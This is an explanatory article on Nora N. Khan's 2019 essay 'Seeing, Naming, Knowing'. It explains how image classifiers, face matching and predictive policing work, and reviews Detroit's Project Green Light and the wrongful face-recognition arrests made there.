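# Nora N. Khan's "Seeing, Naming, Knowing" (2019) on machine vision and classification

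## What is the essay, and how did machine vision work when it appeared?

*Seeing, Naming, Knowing* is an essay of almost 20,000 words on machine vision by the critic Nora N. Khan. Machine vision is software that extracts information from images or video, for example by detecting objects or matching faces. The Brooklyn Rail, a New York journal of art and culture, published the essay in March 2019. Khan came to the subject from literature and art. According to her own biography, she studied at the Iowa Writers' Workshop, edited for the digital-art organisation Rhizome from 2014 to 2021, and was teaching in the Digital + Media department of the Rhode Island School of Design when the essay came out.

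Khan wrote the essay with a grant from the School of Visual Arts in New York, as the first winner of its annual award for critical writing on photography. The Crossed Purposes Foundation funded the award, which was worth $15,000 according to AI-AP's *Honor Roll*. According to the publication notes in Khan's pamphlet, an international group of fourteen writers, curators and educators nominated the topic, and she then had twelve months to write. She did much of the writing in Detroit. The pamphlet, also from 2019, has 51 stapled pages. Some online references wrongly date it to 2017; Khan's own list of books gives that year for a different title, *Fear Indexing the X-Files*.

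The essay has six parts: "Green Light", "City on a Hill", "I See What I Want To", "Bad Naming", "Scaling Virtual Evidence" and "Unreadability and Being Read". It opens on a Detroit pavement, under a camera from Project Green Light, a police scheme that connects cameras at local businesses to a crime centre.

Khan argues that the greater danger of these cameras is how software labels what they record, though people who fear them mostly fear being watched. Being watched is nothing new, she writes, least of all for an immigrant or a person of colour. The label is a newer danger because it outlasts the moment. In her phrase, being badly watched "becomes secondary to being badly named". The person may never learn of the label and has few ways to contest it. It can spread from one database to another until an insurer or a jury mistakes a guess for an observation. In response, Khan proposes a habit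 she calls critical seeing, which means asking who named an image, in what frame and in whose interest.

How much of this is right depends partly on how the software produces its words, and on what happens to them afterwards.

### Building a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each image a label from a fixed list. It learns from a training set, a large collection of examples that people have already labelled. Khan discusses ImageNet, the best-documented training set of the period, which a team under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li first presented in 2009.

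Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) chose the categories for *ImageNet* before they collected the pictures. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into some 80,000 sets of synonyms and nests the sets inside one another, so that "husky" sits under "working dog", which sits under "dog". Khan is right on this point when she writes that the qualities of an image have to be set ahead of time, or the computer has nothing to look for.

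The team then collected images by sending each category's WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. They also lengthened the queries ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per category, most of them useless. In slides from the following year, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li (2010) reported that in the average mammal category, only 26% of the candidates showed the right animal. The figure was 80% for the bottlenose dolphin and 4% for the walrus.

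So people had to check the candidate images. According to Li's slides, checking 10,000 candidates for each of 40,000 categories, three times per image and at two images a second, would take about 19 years of continuous work. That estimate nearly ended the project. The team turned instead to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where anyone can do short tasks for small payments. Workers saw a batch of candidates with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on the images that contained the thing. They were always asked whether an image contained a particular thing, such as a Burmese cat, and never what the image showed. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that they had no alternative labels to choose from.

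The workers often disagreed, so Deng and colleagues used votes to decide. For each category, at least ten workers judged a first sample of images, and the team used the results to calculate how much confidence to place in each combination of votes. Two yes votes and no dissent gave a confidence of 0.97 for "cat" but only 0.83 for "Burmese cat". With two yes votes and one no, the figures were 0.85 and 0.68. Workers then voted on each remaining image until the confidence passed a set threshold, and the team added the image to the category. When an independent group checked a sample from the mammal and vehicle branches, it found 99.7% of the images correct. That is a very good figure, but it measures only whether the named thing is in the picture, and an image can pass that test even if another word describes it better.

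Khan, citing an article on the technology site TechRepublic, writes that ImageNet has 14 million images, which 50,000 workers picked out of a pool of a billion. Other sources support the first two figures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories as of August 2014, up from 3.2 million in 5,247 categories in the founding paper. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) counts 49,000 workers from 167 countries, and *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022) gives approximately fifty thousand. The billion is less certain. Stanford Engineering gives the same number in an article about Li's work, but 10,000 candidates for each of 21,841 categories makes only about 220 million. The billion may include duplicates, or it may just be a round number.

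Most classifiers of the time were not trained on the full ImageNet collection. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that "a model trained on ImageNet" usually means one trained on the 2012 data for an annual competition, which included 1,000 of the categories and about 1.28 million training images.

Training itself is arithmetic. To a computer a photograph is a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. A neural network, the type of program that took over the field after winning the 2012 competition, passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The results depend on millions of adjustable settings, called weights. Out of the last layer comes one raw score $z_k$ for every label $k$ on the list, and a standard formula turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

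$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

During training the correct label is known, so the procedure can compute a penalty, $-\log p_{\text{correct}}$, which is large when the program assigned the correct label a low probability. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty for those images, and moves on to the next ones. After many passes through the training set, the weights stay fixed and the program can score new photographs.

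Khan describes the naming step as a search back through a "database" of categories for a match, which better fits an older kind of method. Deng and colleagues tried one in 2009 that fetched the 100 most similar stored pictures and classified a new picture by a vote among their labels. A trained network keeps only weights from its training examples, so it has no stored pictures to search. Khan does say later in the essay that newer systems skip the matching stage. The difference matters for her claim that labels are hard to revise. If a network has already learned from a wrong label, correcting the training set does not change the network until someone trains it again. A wrong label in a police or insurance record is technically easy to correct, but there are institutional obstacles, since somebody has to know that the label exists and have the standing to get it changed.

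By the competition's standard, these programs were very good when Khan was writing. Li and Deng show the error rate falling from 28% in 2010 to about 3% by the competition's end. Li and Krishna give the best models an accuracy of 97.3%, against roughly 95% for people. Khan writes about the contest as if it still took place every year, but it had ended in 2017. The scoring was lenient in one respect. Each photograph had a single official label, and the widely quoted "top-5" error rate counts a program as right if that label is among its five best guesses. This allows for a photograph of a dog on a sofa, which could reasonably be labelled "dog" or "sofa", but a system that files one word per image has no such allowance.

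### The crouching figure

Khan imagines herself in front of a camera and asks whether the software could tell if her crouch shows fear or aggression. Suppose someone has trained a classifier to do this, with only those two labels. (The numbers here are invented.) The camera films a crouching person, and the network produces raw scores of 1.08 for "fear" and 1.00 for "aggression", which the formula turns into shares of 0.52 and 0.48. The system then stores the top label, "fear", with the time and place, and discards the rest.

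Before the last step, the output was close to "don't know". Suppose the shares are well calibrated, so that among a hundred clips scoring 0.52 for fear, 52 show frightened people. Then 48 of the hundred stored labels are wrong. Because each record contains only the label "fear", nobody reading the records later can tell which ones are wrong, or even that these clips were closer calls than a clip that scored 0.99. A change of lighting might be enough to reverse the shares, and the same person would then be on file as aggressive.

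Operators can easily fix this by storing the confidence score with the label, or by filing no label that scores below, say, 0.9. Operators therefore choose whether to keep a record of the uncertainty, and Khan's argument is strongest against systems whose operators discard it.

Saving the score would still leave another problem. The scores for the listed labels must add up to one, so a person who has crouched to tie a shoelace still comes out as some mixture of fear and aggression. It is also unclear what a model could have learned about such labels from its training set. Ten workers looking at a still of a crouching stranger can all agree and all be wrong about what the stranger felt, whereas a breeder could check whether they had correctly labeled a cat as Burmese.

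### Three operations under one name

Khan uses "machine eye" as shorthand for four uses of automated vision: the mass analysis of people's photographs, facial recognition, predictive policing, and tracking by location, number plate and heat sensor. She groups them because each can produce a statement about what sort of person someone is. The four uses rely on at least three different technical operations, which fail in different ways.

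Classification assigns a thing to a category from a closed list, whereas face matching tests whether two pictures show the same person and needs no such list. A network is trained to convert each face into a string of numbers, so that pictures of the same person give similar strings and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The software measures the distance between two strings and reports a match if it falls below a threshold. The typical error is picking out the wrong person, and how often that happens depends heavily on how many faces the software compares. Khan cites Facebook's DeepFace system, which in 2014 reached 97.35% accuracy on a standard test, but that test consists of pairs of photographs. A hypothetical system that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a thousand would nearly always be right about a single pair, but would return about a thousand false matches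 if it compared one face with a million driving-licence photographs.

The two operations do share methods. Li and Krishna say that a phone that groups photographs by face uses the kinds of algorithms first developed for the ImageNet competition. The operations are still worth distinguishing, and Khan doesn't always do so. At one point she writes of facial recognition software "that tries to guess at criminal facial structures". A program that guesses criminality from a face is a classifier, because it sorts people into kinds. Every objection about the crouching figure would apply to it even if face matching worked perfectly.

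Forecasting need not involve a camera. PredPol, the predictive policing product that Khan discusses, takes in records of past crimes and puts out a map of places where more crime is likely. Khan correctly reports that its method comes from earthquake statistics, but she seems to have misread the technical term "self-excitation", which she explains as the excited movement of people along city streets. In statistics a process is self-exciting when each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. In its simplest form, for a single place, the expected rate of crime at time $t$ is

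$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} g(t - t_i)$$

where $\mu$ is a constant background rate and $g$ is the extra risk that each earlier crime, at time $t_i$, adds and that fades as time passes. Nothing in the formula refers to anyone's movements or appearance. What it does depend on is the list of past crimes, and that list contains only what somebody reported or an officer recorded. A burglary that never reached the police adds nothing to the sum, while a street with more patrols is likely to supply more entries.

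## How does the essay connect seeing, naming and knowing, and what does it propose?

Khan's argument is spread across all six parts of the essay and can be arranged in four steps. First, a camera's partial view of a person produces a label that outlasts the moment. Second, the available labels reflect their makers' view of the world. Third, people treat the software's output as fact. Fourth, the person it describes cannot inspect the reasoning.

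### A label that outlasts the moment

Khan's main example, in the version The Brooklyn Rail printed, is a stop at a liquor store. A Project Green Light camera films someone leaving the shop one afternoon on the way to a Christmas party, and software tags the clip "adult mid-day liquor store". The person forgets the visit, but the tag might later affect their insurance rates, or a jury might watch them run to their car and see it as a sign of guilt.

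The tag in this story is accurate. The harm comes from what the insurer infers from it, and better software would only supply the same tag more reliably. Khan's phrase "badly named" therefore covers both false labels and true labels that somebody reads too much into. The artist Trevor Paglen, whom Khan quotes throughout, had already described a similar case in *Invisible Images (Your Pictures Are Looking At You)* (2016). He imagines a party photograph of an underage woman drinking beer. In an earlier decade it would have gone into a shoebox, but on Facebook an algorithm correctly detects the drinking and informs her car insurer, which adjusts her premium.

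Khan's other example involves no camera, only an algorithm that sorts people by musical taste. Someone in their twenties likes a Norwegian death metal band they discovered at 14, and has never heard about the band's antisemitism or the church its drummer burned. The algorithm puts them in the same group as Nazis in rural Oregon. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in a thousand is a Nazi, but one in a hundred of the band's listeners is. The algorithm has then found a real correlation, since a listener is ten times as likely as the average person to be a Nazi, but anyone who treats the whole group as Nazis is still wrong about 99 listeners in every 100.

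Khan also objects that the label doesn't allow for change. She writes that a job interviewer who sees holes in an applicant's clothes may also misjudge the applicant, but people can revise such judgements, whereas digital records don't fade. Records do last by default, but an operator could delete every tag after thirty days. How long a bad label lasts therefore depends largely on storage policy, which a city can change without changing the software.

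### The view from above

Khan attributes the crude labels to the viewpoint from which designers picture people. She draws on the critic Jenn Frank's description of *Diablo III*, a video game in which the player looks down at an angle on small figures in a dungeon. Frank could see through walls and knew where everyone was, and the figures' quarrels and friendships struck her as funny, like a toy theatre. She also noticed that the artists slightly distort every angle to make the player feel all-seeing. According to Khan, urban planners and simulation scientists share this viewpoint with game designers and often use the same software.

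From that height people look interchangeable. Khan writes that a game may offer any skin colour or hair texture, but the choice doesn't change the rules, and every figure walks and works with the same ease. She connects this to the "just world" belief that people get what they deserve, an idea she takes from Sondra Perry's artwork *Graft and Ash for a Three Monitor Workstation* (2016). In a simulation whose only rule is that hard work leads to a good life, someone who does badly seems defective.

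This part of the argument is sound, and statisticians have a name for the error: omitted-variable bias. Suppose a person's success $y$ depends on their effort $e$ and on the barriers $b$ in their way:

$$y = e - b$$

A model with no term for barriers attributes the whole result to effort, so its estimate of effort is $\hat{e} = y = e - b$. If two people both make an effort of 10, but one faces no barriers and the other faces barriers of 3, the model estimates their efforts as 10 and 7. The second person looks lazier because of their circumstances, even if nobody is prejudiced.

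Khan wants a deeper cause as well, and finds it in an interview she did with Fred Turner, a scholar of Silicon Valley's origins. Turner told her that the Puritans left Europe to be more visible to God and took wealth as a sign that God had chosen them. Technologists, in Turner's account, leave behind bodies and politics for a realm of pure engineering, and money rewards them in turn. Khan adds that the Puritans misnamed Native Americans as "Indians" and savages, and that the names served to justify massacres and broken treaties. (The name "Indians" actually goes back to Columbus, more than a century before the Puritans reached New England.)

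This is a weak explanation of classifiers. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, and nothing in the training procedure depends on Protestant theology. Systems from elsewhere have the same faults. Ye (2024), in *And Then the Hammer Broke*, mentions a Hikvision system in Tianjin, China, that produces detailed psychological profiles of people under surveillance. The Puritan story may help to explain why American engineers came to think of politics as other people's responsibility, which is closer to what Turner says, but it doesn't predict which labels will be wrong. The idea of a view from above suits software that maps a city, but a classifier receives one picture at a time and has no map. The rest of Khan's argument doesn't depend on either idea.

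### Virtual evidence

The third step depends on a book about computer simulation by Aimee Roundtree, who studies how simulations persuade. Roundtree uses "virtual evidence" to mean simulation results that people treat like observations. Programmers turn a theory into equations, fill the gaps with what Roundtree calls "ad hoc reasoning", and run the program. The output looks like data, and people who rely on it soon stop asking where it came from.

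One of Roundtree's examples is the bumblebee, whose wings seem too small to lift its weight. A simulated bee can fly, which helps explain how real bees might do it, although the evidence comes from a model and not from observing a bee in flight. So virtual evidence can be good science. Khan accepts this and even finds some hope in it, because people can revise what they have constructed.

Khan then stretches the term by applying it to the labels that machine vision produces. A classifier doesn't simulate anything, but its output, like a simulation's, is an inference recorded in a file where a reader expects an observation. Scientists can compare the virtual bee with living ones, and they can soon check a hurricane forecast against the actual storm. But there may never be an event that proves a label such as "aggressive" or "untrustworthy" wrong, so the problem with such labels is worse than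 the comparison with simulation suggests.

### Reasoning that nobody can inspect

Khan writes that her dread under the green light in Detroit comes from her "total lack of access" to the logic behind the camera. That phrase covers several obstacles. A passer-by doesn't know whether the system has labelled them, and companies keep their code and data private. Most people also couldn't interpret a network's weights even if a company published them. Laws could require operators to notify people and open their records, but they couldn't make the weights readable.

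Notification alone would achieve quite a lot. Real Life's *Eyes Without a Face* describes how its writer, a vegetarian, looked up the interests that Facebook's software had inferred and found caviar on the list. The writer could spot that error without knowing anything about the algorithm. The writer also wished for access to the hidden labels that machines attach to photographs, to compare them with what a person sees.

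Discussing machines that people understand less and less, Khan says that the AI researcher Paul Christiano embraces their foreignness to human needs. She quotes him as calling the question of which AI is "a good successor" one of the highest impact in moral philosophy. The quotation is close enough, though Christiano offered this only as a best guess, but Khan misreads his position. In the May 2018 blog post she cites, Christiano considers when people should be content to leave the universe to an AI that is not trying to do what they want. The post isn't about machine vision. He calls an AI a good successor if handing it control would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of a properly aligned AI. He strongly prefers to build the aligned AI, because that leaves people time to think before they do anything irreversible, and treats a good successor as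 plan B. He also warns against sympathising with a machine just because it seems human, and compares such a system to an automated PepsiCo. None of this supports Khan's point, and her argument doesn't need the passage.

Khan also describes Christiano as "of Microsoft's OpenAI". Filan (2021) recounts that Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 after his doctorate. But OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment on 22 July 2019, four months after the essay appeared. Microsoft did not own the company later either, as its stake after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 was about 27%, according to 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026).

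### Critical seeing

Khan's remedy is a set of questions that an art critic might ask about a picture. In paraphrase:

- Is there good reason to call this by the name it has?
- In what frame does the image appear?
- Who chose that frame?
- Why did they choose it?
- Does the frame hold up, and on what grounds?
- What does it take for granted about the subject?
- Whose interest does the name serve?

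Khan applies her questions about the frame to a mugshot of a man of colour that she imagines finding online, with tags including "arrests" and "battery". It might be on a government site, in a spam advertisement for local crime reports, or on a far-right page about migrants. The tags would be the same in each case, so a viewer could tell the cases apart only by asking about the frame.

The questions are more useful when applied to two artworks that Khan mentions only briefly. The first is a series by Mimi Ọnụọha. It opened with a website, *Us, Aggregated* (Ọnụọha, 2017), which set her family's photographs beside images that Google's software had classified as similar. The next work, an installation called *Us, Aggregated 2.0* (Ọnụọha, 2018), surrounded a single family picture with photographs that Google had matched to it and tagged "girl". The picture in the middle shows her mother, according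 to NYU, and the other women are strangers.

"Girl" is hardly a justified name for the people the software matched if they are women. The frame is visual resemblance, which Google chose because its image search is meant to find images that look alike. It rests on the assumption that people who look alike belong together, so it leaves out the one relationship that mattered to the artist, that this woman is her mother. A viewer can work this out without seeing any code, but can only guess why the software matched these particular women.

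Khan wrongly describes the installation as dozens of "personal family photos" labelled "girl", when only one picture came from the family. The arrangement of frames encourages this mistake by making a random group look like relatives. Khan made it just after proposing seven questions about frames, which suggests that the habit of asking them is hard to keep up.

In *Machine Readable Hito* (2017), Paglen and the artist Hito Steyerl ran facial-analysis software on many pictures of Steyerl making different expressions. By Khan's account, the software often labelled her a man when she frowned, and rated her as some percentage female when she looked neutral or confused. This is close to a controlled experiment, because the person stays the same while the expression varies. If the gender label changes, at least one label must be wrong, and again nobody needs access to the code to see that. The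 results also expose an assumption that a woman's face doesn't frown. Since the pictures show only one person, they can't establish how often the software fails, or for whom.

In both cases, though, the artists had the labels, while the person outside the liquor store can't question a tag they have never heard of. Khan addresses her remedy to "the everyday person", but by her own account that person is in the worst position to use it. Her questions would be far more useful to the people who read the label, such as jurors or insurance clerks, and to those who write the list of labels. The person under the camera needs to be told that the label exists and to have a right to contest it.

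Khan makes two proposals about the systems themselves. Tags and the assumptions of simulations should stay open to revision, and a wider group, including literary scholars and social scientists, should debate the competing interpretations before anyone settles on one. She doesn't say who would appoint the group or whether a company would have to obey it. At a minute per picture, putting the questions to ImageNet's 14 million images would take one person about 27 years, working around the clock. Putting them to its 21,841 categories, at an hour each, would take about eleven working years, so a dozen people could finish within a year. The group is practical if it reviews the categories and leaves individual images to other checks. It would then catch categories that should not exist, but would miss sound categories applied to the wrong pictures.

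### Do ideas from art apply to machines?

Paglen doubts that a critic's training is useful here. He argues that machines now make most images for other machines, and that a digital photograph is a file that software can process without displaying it. Concepts such as representation and spectacle assume a human viewer, so they produce "wild misinterpretations" when critics apply them to machine vision. Political art also depends on a human viewer. Martha Rosler's *Semiotics of the Kitchen* could turn the kitchen into a kind of prison because people can interpret an image in different ways, but Paglen says that ambiguity doesn't exist for machines.

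Khan quotes Paglen's objection about concepts but confuses it with another of his. She suggests that developers can make machine learning fairer, writes that Paglen "isn't convinced," and then quotes his warning about concepts. In his own essay, Paglen is not convinced that better training data will solve the problem, a doubt Khan largely shares. But she disagrees with him about concepts. She replies that a machine's way of reading, however strange, belongs to a longer history of people interpreting images, and that critics can judge its mistakes by that history. Following the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles, she adds that critics must first learn how the machine reads.

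Paglen's best example supports Khan more than he admits. In January 2016 the company Vigilant Solutions signed contracts with several local governments in Texas. It gave the police number-plate readers, and the governments gave it their lists of unpaid court fines. When a reader finds a listed plate, an officer stops the car, and the driver can either pay on the spot, plus a 25% fee to Vigilant, or go to jail. A plate number needs no interpretation and the driver does owe the money, so an art critic's eye for pictures is useless here. But Khan's questions about who chose the frame and whose interest it serves make the arrangement clear. The objection therefore often applies to her questions about what an image shows, but not to those about institutions.

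Paglen also overstates the point about ambiguity, because the crouching figure's scores were ambiguous until the system stored a single word. He is right, though, that this kind of ambiguity gives an artist little to work with, since a score between two fixed labels can't take on a third meaning.

Trevor Paglen's own exhibitions complicate his position. For a 2017 show, he and a group of computer scientists built software that makes machine images visible to people (The Brooklyn Rail, *TREVOR PAGLEN*, 2017). Hyperallergic's *Trevor Paglen Peers Into the World of Computer Vision* replied that the truly invisible images could not appear in the show, and that saying machines "see" is at most an analogy. That criticism applies equally to Khan's title. Paglen now concedes that images that act on people have existed in every culture, such as icons in premodern rituals, Art in America (2026) reports.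 If so, art historians have long studied such images.

Paglen expects no technical fix, and he thinks make-up designed to fool face recognition will also fail, because developers add such tricks to their training sets. He wants "safe houses", parts of life that markets and police can't reach. Khan, by contrast, hopes people can still build a better machine.

Ye, who doesn't cite Khan, thinks critics have been too quick to treat machine vision as all-seeing. The philosopher Donna Haraway used the term "god trick" for the illusion of seeing everything from nowhere. Ye argues that a machine can't do that because it is a physical thing with particular sensors and training data. When developers wanted their programs to recognise more, they had to collect pictures from many more places and situations, which Ye sees as a practical version of Haraway's view that objectivity comes from combining partial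 perspectives. Ye also borrows Martin Heidegger's example of a carpenter who notices the hammer only when it breaks. In Ye's account, when machine vision fails, people notice the tool and think about what they are using it for. Even people building a weapon must collect and label pictures of an "enemy", so they have to specify whom they mean to kill.

Khan would agree with much of this, since she too insists that every machine is shaped by its makers. They disagree about Ye's claim that machine vision "remains transparent". It may be transparent to the people who assemble the training set, but it isn't to the person on the pavement, and a false tag in an insurer's file can do damage without anyone noticing that the hammer has broken. Ye admits that people may simply repair the hammer and go on using it. More varied photographs also don't settle who chooses the labels, which is Khan's main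 concern.

### Opaque, and seen in full

Near the end of the essay, Khan asks that machines, if they are to predict people, represent them as complex, changeable and "opaque". Her last sentence calls for a world "in which we are seen in full". These wishes conflict. She wants simulations with added layers for history, context and trauma, but a system that held data on a person's traumas would be more intrusive than a camera outside a liquor store. Khan is aware of the risk, and writes earlier that the demand to be legible makes marginalised groups more vulnerable.

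The wishes are compatible if one applies to simulations and the other to records about individuals. A simulation that guides housing policy can include a term for barriers, such as the $b$ in the equation above, and estimate it for whole neighbourhoods without keeping a file on anyone. A record about one person can hold less, with no guesses about character and "unknown" entered where the software can't tell. Khan doesn't make this distinction herself, and her request for "better models of people" could refer to either.

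## What happened in Detroit and in predictive policing after 2019?

Khan's two main cases were unfinished when her essay appeared. Detroit was still adding cameras and had no dedicated policy on face recognition, and PredPol was still selling crime forecasts to police departments.

### What Khan saw and what she imagined

Under Project Green Light, a business buys cameras, which Khan prices at $4,000 each, and connects them to a police crime centre. A flashing green light shows passers-by that the business takes part. Detroit Data's *Project Green Light Locations* dates the start to 1 January 2016, with eight petrol stations. The scheme later grew to more than 850 locations, according to WDET's *Justice Department gives Detroit crime reduction programs 'no effects' ratings*. That count overstates the number of separate sites. The City of Detroit's *BOPC Report* (2020), a list of participants,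 includes eighteen neighbouring addresses on East Jefferson Avenue that share an owner and joined on the same day, as well as a few vacant units elsewhere on the list.

Khan saw the lights herself, and learned from the city and the press that police store the footage but have too few staff to watch it live. She imagined the software that judges a crouch or writes "adult mid-day liquor store," and presents it as a worry about what the cameras could lead to. No such tag appears in the court rulings and settlements from Detroit's wrongful arrests.

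Khan was right that police were pairing cameras with face recognition. Detroit bought the software from DataWorks Plus in 2017 for about $1 million. The police log of face searches begins on 22 February 2017, according to the settlement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Michigan Public's *Lawsuit alleges incorrect facial recognition led to woman’s arrest in Detroit* (2025) wrongly gives the start as October 2020, more than three years later.

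Khan most likely gave Detroit's poverty rate as an unemployment rate. In The Brooklyn Rail, she writes that the most vulnerable people in the city are "hovering right at 35% unemployment". Detroit's official unemployment rate was about 9% in 2018, while the Census Bureau put its poverty rate at 34.5% in 2017. Khan cites no source for her figure, and she may have had a smaller group in mind.

### Four arrests

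In September 2019, six months after the essay, Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners approved a policy that limited face searches to still images and serious crimes. By then police had run the searches that led to two wrongful arrests. Two more people have since sued over arrests in 2023 and 2024.

| Person | Arrest | Where the image came from | Green Light footage? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
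| Michael Oliver | July 2019 | Victim's phone | No | $110,000 settlement |
| Robert Williams | January 2020 | Security video at a Shinola watch shop | No known link | $300,000 and new police rules |
| Porcha Woodruff | February 2023 | Security video at a BP petrol station | Unclear | Judge dismissed her claims in 2025 |
| LaDonna Crutchfield | January 2024 | Police say a number plate led to her | Yes, to look for the car | Sued in 2025 |

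Michael Oliver spent more than two days in jail over a snatched phone. The video still used in his case was distorted and didn't clearly show the thief's face, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. In Williams's case, the software matched the shop's video to his driving-licence photograph, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked Williams out of a photo line-up.

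The city's list of sites that had joined by late August 2018 doesn't include a BP on Van Dyke, the street in Woodruff's case, but the station could have joined later. The investigating officer went to the station in person to get the video, which suggests that it didn't come through the crime centre.

Police acknowledge using Green Light video only in Crutchfield's case, and they deny that they searched for her face. They say they used the video to learn more about a beige Ford Fusion with a partial plate, and that the car led them to a house and then to her. Her lawyer believes they did run a face search, because a heavily redacted report mentions a match from a "database search". According to her lawsuit, a detective showed her pictures of another woman and said, "You got to admit it looks like you". She was at work at the time of the shooting.

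The Project Green Light cameras that frightened Khan are confirmed to have played a part in only one of the four cases. Police can run a face search on any still image, and in Oliver's case the image came from a stranger's phone, so removing the cameras would not have prevented his arrest.

### From a still to a warrant

Woodruff's case is the best documented. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives an almost hour-by-hour account. A man had his car stolen at gunpoint after spending part of the day with a woman he didn't know. The next day a woman returned his phone to a petrol station. The investigating officer took stills of her from security video and sent them to the police Crime Intelligence Unit. The picture was not high-definition, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

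The software returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to one, Woodruff, and two colleagues approved the choice. The court found no evidence of how he had chosen her. Police had introduced three sign-offs after the Williams arrest, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), but all three people approved the wrong woman.

The next day a detective put an eight-year-old mugshot of Woodruff into a photo line-up, and the victim picked her. The man police had caught driving the stolen car had meanwhile told them that the woman was "Trinidad", a Facebook friend. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate still approved the warrant for Woodruff.

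The line-up looks like a second, independent piece of evidence, but it isn't. Its value depends on how much likelier a witness is to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{picked} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{picked} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. They are then 7 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect, so a pick raises a 10% probability of guilt to about 44%. But a face search finds people who look like the culprit. If witnesses pick an innocent look-alike 60% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.2 and a pick raises the same 10% probability to less than 12%, because the witness has mostly confirmed that the software found a good likeness.

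Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The investigating officer saw immediately that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video. The officer told a superior, but said she could not "just disregard the warrant". She rang the prosecutor's office and reached nobody. At the hearing that day the officer told the magistrate that they had the wrong person, and the magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Police released Woodruff at seven in the evening, and she went to hospital with contractions. Two days later the same officer applied for Woodruff's phone records, stating there was probable cause and leaving out the pregnancy. The charges stood until 7 March, 19 days after the arrest.

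This is close to what Khan feared. Police used a computer's ranking of similar faces to put Woodruff's name on a warrant, and the identification still counted against her after the officer who had requested the warrant stopped believing it. The case differs from Khan's account because the software did not classify Woodruff as a type of person. It returned 73 possible identities, and people made one of them a suspect. Looking at Woodruff was also enough to disprove the identification, but it could not have refuted a tag such as "untrustworthy".

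Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit on 5 August 2025. She called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but found Woodruff hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause or had knowingly misled anyone. She left open whether the face search had tainted the line-up. The American Civil Liberties Union had argued that it had, and Levy found its points on the technology's limits compelling, but Woodruff's lawyer had told the court he was not adopting the argument. Levy added that the officer would probably have had immunity anyway, since no court had previously warned police against relying on such a search. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

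### The 2024 settlement

The Williams settlement did more to change police practice. Under its rules:

- Police may not arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, on the strength of a face search and a line-up alone.
- They need independent evidence against a person before they put that person in a photo line-up.
- The officer who runs the line-up must not know which photograph shows the suspect, and shows the pictures one at a time.
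- The witness must have seen the suspect in person, which would have ruled out the contractor in Williams's case.
- Police may not run face recognition on live or recorded video, or use it for predictions or immigration checks.

The city also agreed to audit every case since February 2017 in which an arrest or warrant followed a face search, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. The ACLU calls the policy the strongest of any police department in the nation (*Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*). Khan's essay describes a scenario in which a driver with a suspended licence is arrested on the way into a pharmacy. Under the new rules, police may not run a face search for that offence, though a number-plate reader could still find the car.

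Some of the rules resemble Khan's questions about frames. The examiner must attach the original still, list whatever makes it unreliable, and warn the reader that every result is false if the culprit's photograph isn't in the database. The standard form has a field for the number of candidates the software returned, but not for the chosen candidate's score, so a reader still can't tell a near-tie from a clear match. In Oliver's lawsuit, it took a court order to release the scores and the other candidates.

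### Did the cameras reduce crime?

The case for Green Light rests on the finding that most crime happens at relatively few addresses, which is the starting point of *The Effect of Integrated CCTV Camera Systems on Crime in Public Places* (Circo, 2018). However, a simple before-and-after comparison at those addresses would overstate the cameras' effect, because a shop that joins after a year of unusually high crime will probably have less crime the next year even without a camera.

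Researchers therefore compared participating businesses with similar ones that had not joined. CrimeSolutions' *Project Green Light Detroit*, a programme review by the US Justice Department, reports that property crime around the participants fell significantly in the first year, but that the scheme had no significant effect on violent crime or disorder. After a further study, CrimeSolutions still rates the scheme ineffective against violent crime and disorder. These studies could have missed a small benefit, because violent crime near any single shop is rare.

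A four-year evaluation by Michigan State University was more favourable. In *Study*, a report for The Detroit News, Ferretti and Hunter write that the scheme "likely contributed" to a significant fall in carjackings, robberies and shootings since 2016. The evaluation could not determine how much of the fall was due to the cameras. The matched comparison is a better guide to their effect, and it provides evidence that they reduced theft, but not that they reduced shootings.

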